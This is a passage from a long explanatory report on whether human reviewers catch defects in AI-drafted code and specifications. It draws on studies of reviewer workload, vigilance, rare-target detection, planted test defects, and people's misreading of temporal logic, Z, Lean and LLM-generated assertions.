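With more developers active as well, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Because the changes were also longer, each reviewer's load in lines of code more than doubled.

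| Share of all pull requests | Early in the study | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Silent approval (approved without a comment) | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The share of all pull requests approved without a written comment stayed at about half, but there were now many more of them. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with no written comment rose from a little over half to about 70 percent.

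Reviewers who approve a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. Half of all changes were approved without comment even before most developers used AI, and many of those were presumably small and correct. Careful reviewers are less likely to have had nothing to say about nearly all of the additional changes, which were longer. They probably had time for about three thorough reviews a month and approved the rest after a quicker look, but this is an inference because the records don't include reading times.

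The slowest tenth of the changes that received written comments also took longer to merge. Before the increase, they took at least 63 hours from first commit (saved piece of work) to merge. This threshold reached 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Waiting times across all changes recovered because more changes bypassed human reviewers. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

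### The evidence that quality held up

The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it broke something) declined slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

Reviewers also did not approve AI-written changes more readily than other changes. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments, and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge. The decline in reviewing therefore seems to come from the volume of changes rather than greater trust in the AI's work. If so, a company could expect a similar decline from any source of changes that grew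 as fast.

The lost reviews may have added little. AI reviewers may have caught the same bugs, or the human comments may have been mostly about style. Either would explain why reverts stayed flat, and the study can't rule out either one.

But a revert only happens when somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing it is the best remedy. Counting reverts therefore leaves out faults that developers repair in a later change, faults that no user has encountered yet, and code that works but will be hard to modify later. The researchers had no records of outages or customer complaints. They also note that the company may have used AI for its safer changes, and that the share of changes reverted falls if the total number of changes grows faster than people discover mistakes. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but leave open whether it declined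 slowly.

Reverts would show even less about errors in a specification. When the bank eventually notices that a reviewer approved the £500 limit without comment, someone changes the requirement and then the code, and the records show an ordinary update, not a revert.

### Whether specifications would go the same way

All of this evidence is about code and comes from one company with conditions unusually favorable to AI. There appears to be no comparable record for specifications, such as a count of how many AI-drafted requirements documents people approve unread or without comment. The Lucent and JPL figures describe documents that people wrote when writing took far longer than reading.

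Other studies of code agree in part. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations and counted 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds was no higher. The extra effort per AI-written change is small in both comparisons, and the growth in volume matters much more.

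Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they decide which AI-written changes are worth reviewing. Most respondents would not reject a change just because an AI wrote it. They wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility afterwards. Without these, they were inclined to postpone or refuse the review.

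A developer who asks Kiro or Spec Kit for a specification is usually also its reviewer, so no colleague can send it back as too long or poorly explained. Approving it takes one click, and Kiro's Quick Spec option removes that step. But the developer wants the feature to work, so they have more reason to read the draft than someone with a queue of other people's changes. Only measurements could show which of these opposing effects is stronger.

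The company's growth figures allow a rough projection for the four reviewers with 200 pages a week. If their volume grows by a factor of 3.1 and their number by a factor of 1.5, six people will have 30 hours a week to review 620 pages. To read everything, they would need to cover about 21 pages an hour, twice the pace of the JPL and Lucent reviewers. At the JPL and Lucent pace, they would leave slightly more than half of the pages unread.

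## Do reviewers miss more when they are tired or when defects are rare?

The projection for the six reviewers assumes that they read equally well every hour and that defects are equally easy to notice however rare they are. Psychologists have tested both assumptions for decades, mostly on people who watch displays or search images. Their results suggest that when people set their own pace, tiredness does less harm than the usual advice implies. Rarity often does more harm than tiredness, and it could become a bigger problem as AI drafts improve and defects become rarer.

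### Watching a clock for two hours

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft kept missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why. He devised a test in which people watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. Sessions lasted more than two hours, and according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people made mistakes.

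Mackworth published the first results in 1948. People detected fewer double steps after the first half hour, a fall that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the fall. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

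*Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. The decline is larger in tasks where signals are brief and in tasks where events follow one another quickly, according to the same paper.

A person may detect less because they have become worse at telling a double step from a single one, or because they see the difference as well as before but want to be surer before they report it. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell good from bad, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before objecting. False alarms help show which has changed, because a person who needs more evidence reports fewer real signals and also raises fewer false alarms.

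Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether fatigue or the rarity of targets causes the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe an early review in which more than ten studies found no loss of sensitivity, and those that did find a loss came largely from two researchers using a clock test. A third possibility is that people stop looking at the display for a while. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek still treated the cause as an open question in *Advances in vigilance research* (September 2026).

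### An hour of searching at one's own pace

Reviewing a specification is more like screening airport baggage than watching for double steps in the clock test. A double step lasts only a moment, so a watcher whose mind wanders will miss it, whereas a reviewer can go back and reread the text. Baggage screeners also decide when to move on from an X-ray image, and they have to give a verdict on every bag.

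European rules limit X-ray baggage screeners to 20 minutes at a time. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, suspects that the limit comes from laboratory research on vigilance and tests whether screeners need it. In the first study, 71 professional screeners searched images for 60 minutes, either straight through or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Sensitivity did not fall in either group, and the breaks did not affect detection, although the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

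Buser then followed screeners at a European airport for four months. Those in the study group could work for up to an hour and stop earlier if they felt tired, and on average they stopped after 35 minutes. Software inserted weapons into the images of some real bags so that misses could be counted. Screeners caught a smaller share of these weapons as a session went on, but only when they were checking many bags a minute. As sessions went on, they also spent slightly less time on each image and sent fewer bags for a hand search.

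Buser describes an earlier study at another airport that found a fall of two percentage points in sessions of up to 30 minutes. That fall also appeared only under a high workload, which in that study meant more than 5.4 images a minute.

These screeners seem to have become more willing to let a bag through, but not much worse at recognising a weapon. A tired reviewer of specifications may likewise approve more drafts without comment. AI tools that produce drafts faster than people can read them create the workload conditions in which the screeners' detection rate fell.

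A bag screener can forget each bag after deciding on it, but a reviewer looking for contradictions in a specification has to remember earlier pages. Reviewers may therefore get worse within an hour even if screeners do not. Fagan's two-hour limit and Smart Bear's limit of 60 to 90 minutes are still sensible precautions, but neither is based on a count of the defects reviewers missed before and after that point.

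### The last file gets less attention

The evidence about where a defect sits in the material is more direct. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a code change in five short files, two of which contained a planted defect. Roughly half of the reviewers saw one of these two files first and the other last, and the rest saw them the other way round.

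One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2, although a comment above the code said they should get 10 percent off. Reviewers found it 61 percent of the time (34 of 56) when its file came first and 36 percent of the time (18 of 50) when it came last. The other defect was a missing instruction that caused the wrong shipping charge on British orders. The difference for that defect was smaller, 52 percent against 43 percent, and could be due to chance.

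Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. The whole change had only about 250 lines, so they were unlikely to have been exhausted by the end and probably just gave the last file less time. Most believed that the position of the defects had not affected whether they found them.

The same pattern appears in ordinary work. Fregnan and colleagues analysed 219,476 pull requests and found that files shown later received fewer comments, even after accounting for change size and for test files, which tend to come last in the alphabet. In 330,343 other pull requests, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) found in *Does Order Matter?* that 56.7 percent of files shown first were later part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5 percent of those shown thirtieth. This difference is small, and files late in the alphabet may differ in other ways. The odds that any given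 file received a comment also fell by about 8.7 percent with each file added to a pull request.

AI-drafted specifications also come as several files in a fixed order. Two people reviewing such a draft can start at opposite ends so that they don't both neglect the same pages.

### When there is little to find

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often a target appeared in an artificial baggage-screening task. When half of the images contained a target, people missed 7 percent of the targets. When one image in a hundred contained one, they missed 30 percent, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. Psychologists call the share of items with a target the target's prevalence, and they call the higher miss rate at low prevalence the prevalence effect.

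Trained people also miss more when targets are rare. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of images. Banned objects were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners did best in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. Buser's 71 screeners worked under two conditions, with a threat in one of every eight images or one of every two. When threats were scarcer, they caught a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

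Figures from everyday practice are harder to interpret because real tumours and weapons may be hard to see as well as rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. But screeners at a European airport that Buser studied caught 79.5 percent of the prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them.

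*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which about half of the items contained a target with one in which at most 30 percent did. When targets were rarer, people required much more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change consistently. The largest shifts came from small studies, which suggests that the average is too high, but nearly all the evidence shows a shift in the same direction.

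In some tasks, people miss rare targets partly because their response has become a physical habit. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people who almost always answer "absent" may press the button before they have finished deciding, and they can often correct themselves if given the chance. A developer who has approved 30 sound drafts in a row could similarly click too soon.

### How much evidence an ideal reviewer would demand

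Signal detection theory can also predict how far the criterion ought to move. Suppose a reviewer's impression of how wrong each requirement looks can be expressed as a number. The number averages 0 for sound requirements and 2 for defective ones, and in each group it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is the sensitivity, d′, which here is 2. The curves overlap, so some sound requirements look worse than some defective ones.

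The reviewer has to choose a cut-off and object to everything above it. An ideal reviewer chooses the one that makes the total cost of misses and false alarms as low as possible. The share of defects caught is then:

detection rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′)

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of requirements that are defective, ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

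If half of the requirements are defective and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, β is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The reviewer catches Φ(1), or 84 percent, of the defects. If only 2 percent of the requirements are defective, β is 49 and its logarithm is about 3.89, so the reviewer catches Φ(1 − 1.95), or about 17 percent. If a miss is instead 50 times as bad as a false alarm, β falls to 0.98 and the detection rate returns to about 84 percent.

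| Defective requirements | Cost of a miss | Defects caught | Defects missed per 1,000 requirements | False alarms per 1,000 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 84% | 79 | 79 |
| 10% | Same as a false alarm | 46% | 54 | 16 |
| 2% | Same as a false alarm | 17% | 17 | 2 |
| 2% | 50 times a false alarm | 84% | 3 | 158 |

These numbers are calculated, as nobody has measured the sensitivity of specification reviewers. The calculation assumes that the two curves have equal spreads, which Buser's results show is not true for X-ray images. People may also move their criterion less than the ideal reviewer would. An ideal observer who weighed misses and false alarms equally and missed 7 percent of targets at 50 percent prevalence would miss about 53 percent at 1 percent prevalence, whereas Wolfe's volunteers missed 30 percent.

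The reviewer in the third row misses 17 of the 20 defects without being lazy or tired. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, this is the best policy, because a lower cut-off would add more false alarms than it prevented misses. In a specification, though, the two are seldom equally bad. A developer can answer a needless question about the withdrawal limit in a minute, while a wrong limit goes into the program and then into every cash machine. In the last row, where misses are treated as worse, the reviewer raises more than nine false alarms for every defect found.

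Telling reviewers to be careful may not be enough to move them from the third row to the fourth, since urging didn't help Mackworth's watchers. Incentives have worked somewhat better. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, although frequency still influenced their search more than reward did. A team that treats false alarms as embarrassing discourages its reviewers from flagging possible defects.

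### What better drafts would do to the detection rate

Defects in requirements have not been rare so far. The NASA cash machine document and JPL's requirements both had more than one defect per page. Individual reviewers in the experiments still found only about 25 percent of defects, so rarity cannot be the main reason they missed so many.

If AI drafts improve, their defects will become rarer, which could also make reviewers more likely to miss each one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that people miss a larger share of errors in AI output in general when errors are rare, so checking can become more expensive as the output gets more accurate. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which shows that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. Both arguments are theoretical, and neither includes measurements of people reviewing specifications.

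Suppose a better model reduces the share of defective requirements from 10 to 2 percent. According to the table, the ideal reviewer's detection rate then drops from 46 to 17 percent, and the number of missed defects drops from 54 to 17 per 1,000 requirements. A fivefold reduction in the draft's defects therefore leads to only about a threefold reduction in the approved version.

One kind of defect can also be rare while others are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on data from a phone game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal items in luggage. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who keeps finding vague phrases may stop looking for a wrong number.

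The prevalence effect may be weaker in specification review, because reviewers seldom learn what they missed, and when they do, it may be months later. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift was much larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Several studies without such feedback found no prevalence effect, including one on road hazards and one in which novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. In some classification tasks, people became more willing to report a target as it got rarer.

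Other evidence shows that people can miss rare targets without this feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students had practised with feedback but received none in the main part. The experimenters did tell them how many cells in each block were cancerous. When 10 percent were, the students missed 51.1 percent of them on average. Knowing that targets are rare may therefore be enough, and a developer whose AI tool has a good record knows something similar. (Whether the developer also trusts the tool too much is a separate question.)

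When these students voted, their majority decisions missed even more of the rare cancerous cells than individuals did, because when each voter is wrong more than half the time, the majority is wrong even more often. Inspection teams avoid this problem if they keep every comment, whether or not most members agree with it.

### Planting defects to keep reviewers alert

Many attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes several in which experimenters made people wait before answering, filmed them, or used an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not looked at yet. None of these removed the effect. Adding a second reader has had mixed results.

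One change of instruction did remove the effect. When experimenters asked people to point to the object that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was there, people often pointed to the real one. But the effect returned when they also had to say whether the object they had chosen was a target. Asking a reviewer for the most doubtful requirement on each page might help in the same way, but it would also produce a false alarm on every page without a defect.

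Planted targets have worked better. The software that added weapons to the images in Buser's field study is called threat image projection, and airports typically use it on about 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. Screeners learn that the threat was fictional immediately after their decision. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, the system makes targets more frequent and gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. It also lets airports measure each screener's performance.

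Becker and colleagues tested the principle with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in 10 percent of 250 ordinary trials. The researchers planted 50 extra trials among these, each containing a T and followed by the answer. This helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, while false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. In a later experiment with two target letters, planted targets raised the detection rate from 68.0 to 75.6 percent.

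When the experimenters planted only one letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other one. Eye tracking suggested that this was because planted items drew the eye towards similar objects without making the search more thorough. A final experiment indicated that the gain came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone.

Epping and colleagues found a similar benefit outside the laboratory, on a platform where people label medical images. In the ordinary images, 20 percent of the cells were cancerous. These were mixed with images that gave feedback, and people missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed one than when only 20 percent did. Their errors also became more evenly balanced between misses and false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tried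 earlier, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. For mammograms, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

Evidence from airports mainly supports using planted items to measure performance. Buser compared screeners' results on planted images with their results in 1,194 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more of the real items. This does not prove that the planted images made anyone better at screening. Screeners also seem to learn the images over time, so Buser recommends replacing some of them every year.

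No one appears to have tested this remedy on people who review specifications, but it would be easy to try. Before a review, software could change the withdrawal limit from £300 to £500 or delete the sentence about a jammed machine. The experiments with letters suggest that planting only wrong numbers would not help reviewers notice omissions, so the software would have to delete requirements as well as alter them. It would also have to restore the original text before an AI model builds anything from it.

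Buser found that a reasonably reliable score for a screener requires about 100 planted images. If one defect were planted in every ten pages, a reviewer who reads 50 pages a week would need 20 weeks to see 100. The planted defects could also help to estimate how many genuine ones remain in a draft. But one every ten pages would hardly change how common defects seem in a document that already has more than one per page. Planting defects to keep reviewers alert is therefore worthwhile only when drafts are good enough for a reviewer to read many pages without finding anything wrong.

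## Can people tell whether a formal specification says what was meant?

Unlike someone reading plain English, a reviewer of a formal specification has to work out what each formula allows before judging whether that is what was meant. Researchers have often assumed that people can check formulas easily because formulas have exact meanings. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described specifications in temporal logic (logic about what happens when) as interpretable by people. None had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors, so Siu and colleagues ran a test themselves.

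### Would this rule always win the game?

Researchers asked 62 adults to judge rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue side wins if it brings a flag home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Each rule limits the routes that blue may take, and a computer could pick any route that obeys it.

The rules were in signal temporal logic, which attaches time windows to conditions. "F[0,20] flag" means that blue reaches the flag at some point between steps 0 and 20, and "G[0,20] safe" means that blue stays safe throughout. The sign ∧ means "and". An invented rule of this kind might be:

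F[0,20] flag ∧ F[0,20] home ∧ G[0,20] safe

Blue can obey this rule and win by reaching the flag at step 10 and getting home at step 18. But if blue starts at home, it meets the "home" condition at step 0, so it can walk to the flag, stay there and lose without breaking the rule. A reader who stops after finding the winning route will approve the rule.

After some practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 rules, each paired with a map. They had three possible answers: every route that obeys the rule wins, no route can obey it, or some route obeys it and loses. On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would give 33 percent. But "always wins" was the correct answer for half of the rules in the pool, so giving that answer every time would have averaged 50 percent.

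Participants usually judged valid rules correctly but usually misjudged rules that allowed a loss, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning route instead of considering all the routes a rule permits. In a specification review, this is the more harmful kind of error, because the reader approves formulas that permit a failure.

Unfamiliar symbols do not seem to explain the result. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The length and nesting of the rules made no significant difference either, although even the longest rule had only 49 symbols.

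Thirteen of the participants were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Greater familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28), and scores within the familiar group varied widely. These 13 were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip a second check.

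Most participants were members of the public who had only just been introduced to the notation, and a wrong answer cost them 67 cents. Siu and colleagues do not treat the 45 percent figure as a forecast for real systems. Still, a developer whose AI tool has started producing formulas may have had no more practice than these volunteers.

### Programmers judging formulas that an AI wrote

A more recent experiment is closer to that developer's situation. For *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) recruited 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions. Each function came with an English description and an assertion, a line of code that checks whether the function's result is acceptable. Older GPT models had written the assertions, half of which were wrong.

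The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions and 49 percent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They took an average of 123 seconds when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one.

The widest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The wrong assertion did not remove duplicates from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it required the answer [1, 1] instead of the correct answer, [1]. Of the programmers who saw the wrong assertion, 10 percent noticed the error, whereas 92 percent of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

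The programmers objected to 49 percent of the wrong assertions and 26 percent of the right ones. Pooled over everyone, these rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, far below the 2 used in the earlier calculation about rare defects. The conditions were favourable, since the programmers saw one short formula at a time and were asked directly whether it was correct. In a long draft where few formulas are wrong, the prevalence effect would probably push the detection rate below 49 percent.

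### Two small formulas and what people take them to mean

Some mistakes come from misreading the notation. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying these mistakes after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to linear temporal logic contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Linear temporal logic resembles the logic in the game, but it counts steps and has no time windows.

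Consider a formula for the cash machine:

request → F paid

It looks like a promise that the machine eventually pays every request. But a temporal formula applies only to the first moment unless an operator extends it. This one means that if a request is present at the start, payment follows at some point. A machine that pays the first customer and ignores everyone afterwards would comply. The promise for every request needs a G ("always") around the whole formula:

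G(request → F paid)

In the study, the formula that exposed this misreading meant that if a red light is on now, it will be on three steps later. Four of the participating researchers read an "always" into it, as did four of the eleven students in the final round.

Another formula uses U, for "until":

waiting U paid

The formula requires the machine to keep showing "please wait" until it pays, and also requires it to pay eventually. Many people overlook the second requirement and think the formula allows the machine to wait forever. About half of a class of 57 students made this mistake, as did most of the eleven students in the final round and two researchers.

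A reviewer who overlooks the guarantee in "until" thinks the formula is weaker than it is, and may ask for a condition that is already there. Reading in an "always" that isn't there makes the formula seem stronger than it is, so the reviewer may approve a rule that protects only the first customer.

Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English, and about 23 percent of the students' answers and 15 percent of the researchers' were wrong. Error rates were higher for translating English into formulas, at 47 and 28 percent. This is mildly encouraging for AI drafting, since the AI writes the formulas and the person only has to read them. But the reading task tested whether people understood what a formula means, which is easier than judging whether it captures somebody's purpose.

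Their surveys also included yes-or-no questions about whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that people did better than in the game. Right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in every case but one, which involved sequences that broke the formula, so the bias towards approval appeared here too.

Earlier research by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested people who knew Z, a specification notation based on sets and logic. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* reports four experiments with 120 participants. In one experiment, on if-then statements, participants chose a conclusion from four options. When they were given "if p then q" and "p", 98 percent of their answers were correct. This fell to 73 percent when the second statement was "not p", from which nothing follows.

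In the same experiment, people did better with realistic examples, such as a nuclear reactor's controls, than with colours and shapes (90 versus 79 percent). In the other experiments, the abstract versions were often easier. A formula about cash machines may therefore lead readers to rely on what they know about cash machines instead of what the formula requires.

In a small pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating one simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues point out that peer reviewers may miss such errors, because a colleague who shares the misreading will confirm it.

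Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, are more optimistic. They tested 25 students near the end of a university course on Z. The students correctly answered 89 percent of questions about symbols, 79 percent of those about implications and 63 percent of those about incomplete operations. They scored 83 percent on a single implication and 66 percent on one nested inside another. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer conclude that about two months of modest training is enough to understand specifications, and that the findings of Vinter and colleagues do not necessarily hold. Siu and colleagues object that everyone tested was taking a course on the subject at the time, and that the best score was for recognising symbols. The results hardly conflict, since both studies put accuracy on if-then statements at around 80 to 90 percent. The dispute is mostly about whether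 that is good enough.

The score for incomplete operations matters most for a reviewer looking for omissions. In a program, a variable that an instruction doesn't mention keeps its value, but in Z, a variable that an operation may change but doesn't mention can take any value afterwards. If the withdrawal operation reduces the account balance but leaves out the customer's daily total, a program that resets the total to zero after each withdrawal still satisfies the specification. The students probably read the specification as if it were a program and assumed that unmentioned variables kept their values.

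### Specifications that had already passed their tests

All these studies used small exercises. The best evidence on complete AI-drafted specifications comes from Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*. They used language models to turn 3,037 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each Lean file has four main parts:

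- a precondition, which defines the inputs that the program must handle;
- a postcondition, which defines a correct output;
- a runnable version of the postcondition, for use on test cases;
- the program itself.

Every file had passed a fixed set of tests and a review by AI judges. One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, then compared 300 of the files with the original problem descriptions, part by part and without AI help. An error counted only if the reviewer could supply a test case that exposed it.

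The reviewer found errors in 21 of the 300 problems. The team later found an error in one more while trying to prove the programs correct. The 22 problems contained 23 faulty parts, because one problem had two.

| Part of the file | Faulty |
|---|---|
| Precondition | 3 |
| Postcondition | 10 |
| Runnable version of the postcondition | 0 |
| Program | 10 |

Thirteen of the 23 errors were in the specification and ten were in the program. The difference matters because a proof can expose a faulty program only if the specification is right. Easy problems had errors more often than hard ones (seven of 72, compared with four of 73).

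Wang and colleagues also counted the specification errors by how they had found them. This list has 14 entries, apparently because it includes a problem with decimal arithmetic that the other count leaves out. The team found nine of the 14 through review alone, two through proof attempts alone, and three through both. In the nine cases found only by review, they had already proved that the postcondition and its runnable version agreed, but both were wrong in the same way.

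The reviewer found 12 of the 14 known specification errors, whereas reviewers of requirements documents typically find 25 percent. The share is higher partly because the 14 include only errors that somebody found. The overlap between the errors found by review and those found by proof can be used to estimate how many were missed. The reviewer also had a precise problem description to compare each file with, and had to produce a test case.

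One of the two errors that got past the reviewer is a formula of this shape:

∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B

Here ∀ i means "for every number i", and ↔ means "exactly when". To see what went wrong, suppose a cash machine's log contains n = 3 withdrawals, numbered 0 to 2, and a program reports the large ones. Let A stand for "the report flags withdrawal i" and B for "withdrawal i is over £300". The formula then seems to require that, for every withdrawal in the log, the report flags it exactly when it is over £300. With brackets, that would be:

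∀ i, i < n → (A ↔ B)

But Lean applies → before ↔, much as arithmetic applies multiplication before addition, so the computer reads:

∀ i, (i < n → A) ↔ B

The table shows the results of applying both versions to a correct report. Withdrawal 0 was for £100, withdrawal 1 was for £350, and there is no withdrawal 3.

| i | i < 3 | A (flagged) | B (over £300) | Intended formula | Formula as Lean reads it |
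|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | false | true | true |
| 1 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | false | true | **false** |

In logic, an if-then statement with a false condition is true. The intended formula is therefore true for i = 3, despite the missing withdrawal. As Lean parses it, the bracket on the left is true while B is false, so the two sides differ. The formula has to hold for every i, so this one failure rejects the report. Lean's version would reject any other report too, just as the faulty postcondition in the study rejected every output.

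Tests could not expose this error, because they ran the other version of the postcondition. The proof attempt exposed it, because no program can satisfy a condition that rejects everything. Proving a program correct helps less when a condition is too loose, because that makes the proof easier.

In a separate check, the team sampled 100 specifications written by two models it had trained for the task. All 100 had passed the tests and the AI judges. Two reviewers each read 60 and agreed on all 20 that they both read. They found ten wrong specifications. In every one, the postcondition was right but the precondition lacked a constraint on the inputs. The missing constraint was a guarantee that the answer fits in a 32-bit integer in three cases, a range of values or permitted characters in three, a rule about the structure of the input in three, and a time format in one.

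A cash machine specification would have the same defect if it omitted the requirement that a withdrawal be a positive amount. The program would then have to handle a request for minus £50 correctly. This does less harm than a wrong postcondition because the specification is still right for every input that should occur. Random tests missed these defects because random inputs rarely fall near the boundary of a missing constraint.

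All ten defects were omissions, which reviewers usually find hard to notice. These reviewers could compare each specification with a list of constraints in the problem description, so they didn't have to work out for themselves what might be missing. A developer working only from a two-sentence request has no such list, but could make one by writing down the permitted inputs before asking the AI for a draft.

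### Translations, examples and training

Translating formulas back into English has had disappointing results so far. English text did not make players of the flag game more accurate. Kaufman and Murali added AI-written explanations to some of their assertions and found no overall gain, even from explanations that matched the assertion exactly. When the explanations left out a condition, programmers judged 54 percent of assertions correctly, compared with 63 percent when they had no explanation, though that difference could be due to chance. They did significantly worse with these incomplete explanations than with exact ones, and they were more confident than when they had no explanation.

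Translation removes the symbols, but the reader still has to work out everything the rule permits. It is also hard to tell that a translation is incomplete without reading the formula, which the translation was supposed to make unnecessary.

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether concrete examples help people judge rules in a similar game. Each of 55 people judged ten rules valid or invalid. One group simply judged the rules. A second had to draw routes first: three that obeyed the rule and won before answering "valid", or one that obeyed it and lost before answering "invalid". A third group also drew routes, but software checked that each one obeyed the rule. Average accuracy was 65 percent, where guessing would give 50, and the three groups did not differ significantly.

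With so few people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. In the group with software checks, Hurley and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the person had given up on drawing routes and guessed, which lowered that group's score. But the exercise also had a weakness, because three winning routes show that a rule permits winning but not whether it also permits losing.

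Readers seldom look for a counterexample before they suspect that something is wrong. Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. The programmers had a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they decided an assertion was wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they had become suspicious first and used the example to confirm their suspicion. It may work better if software finds an unusual case that the formula allows and readers judge whether it is acceptable. Siu and colleagues propose showing examples alongside a specification, and also asking people to choose the valid one from several, but they did not test either idea.

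Training helps somewhat. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, the researchers who took part misread fewer formulas than the students did, and among the Z users, accuracy on if-then statements rose with years of experience (a correlation of 0.41). According to Siu and colleagues, *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998) found that years of experience best predicted accuracy, while short courses helped people to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly. Among the 86 Python programmers, neither general experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted how well they judged them. A two-day course in the notation would probably reduce misreadings of "until" without making people much better at noticing that a rule permits a loss.

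Changing how formulas are written may take less effort than improving reviewers' ability to read them. The results for Z suggest avoiding nested implications and stating what each operation does in every case, which Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer recommend. Brackets around A ↔ B would have prevented the grouping error in Lean. An AI tool can follow such rules in every draft without adding to the reviewer's work.

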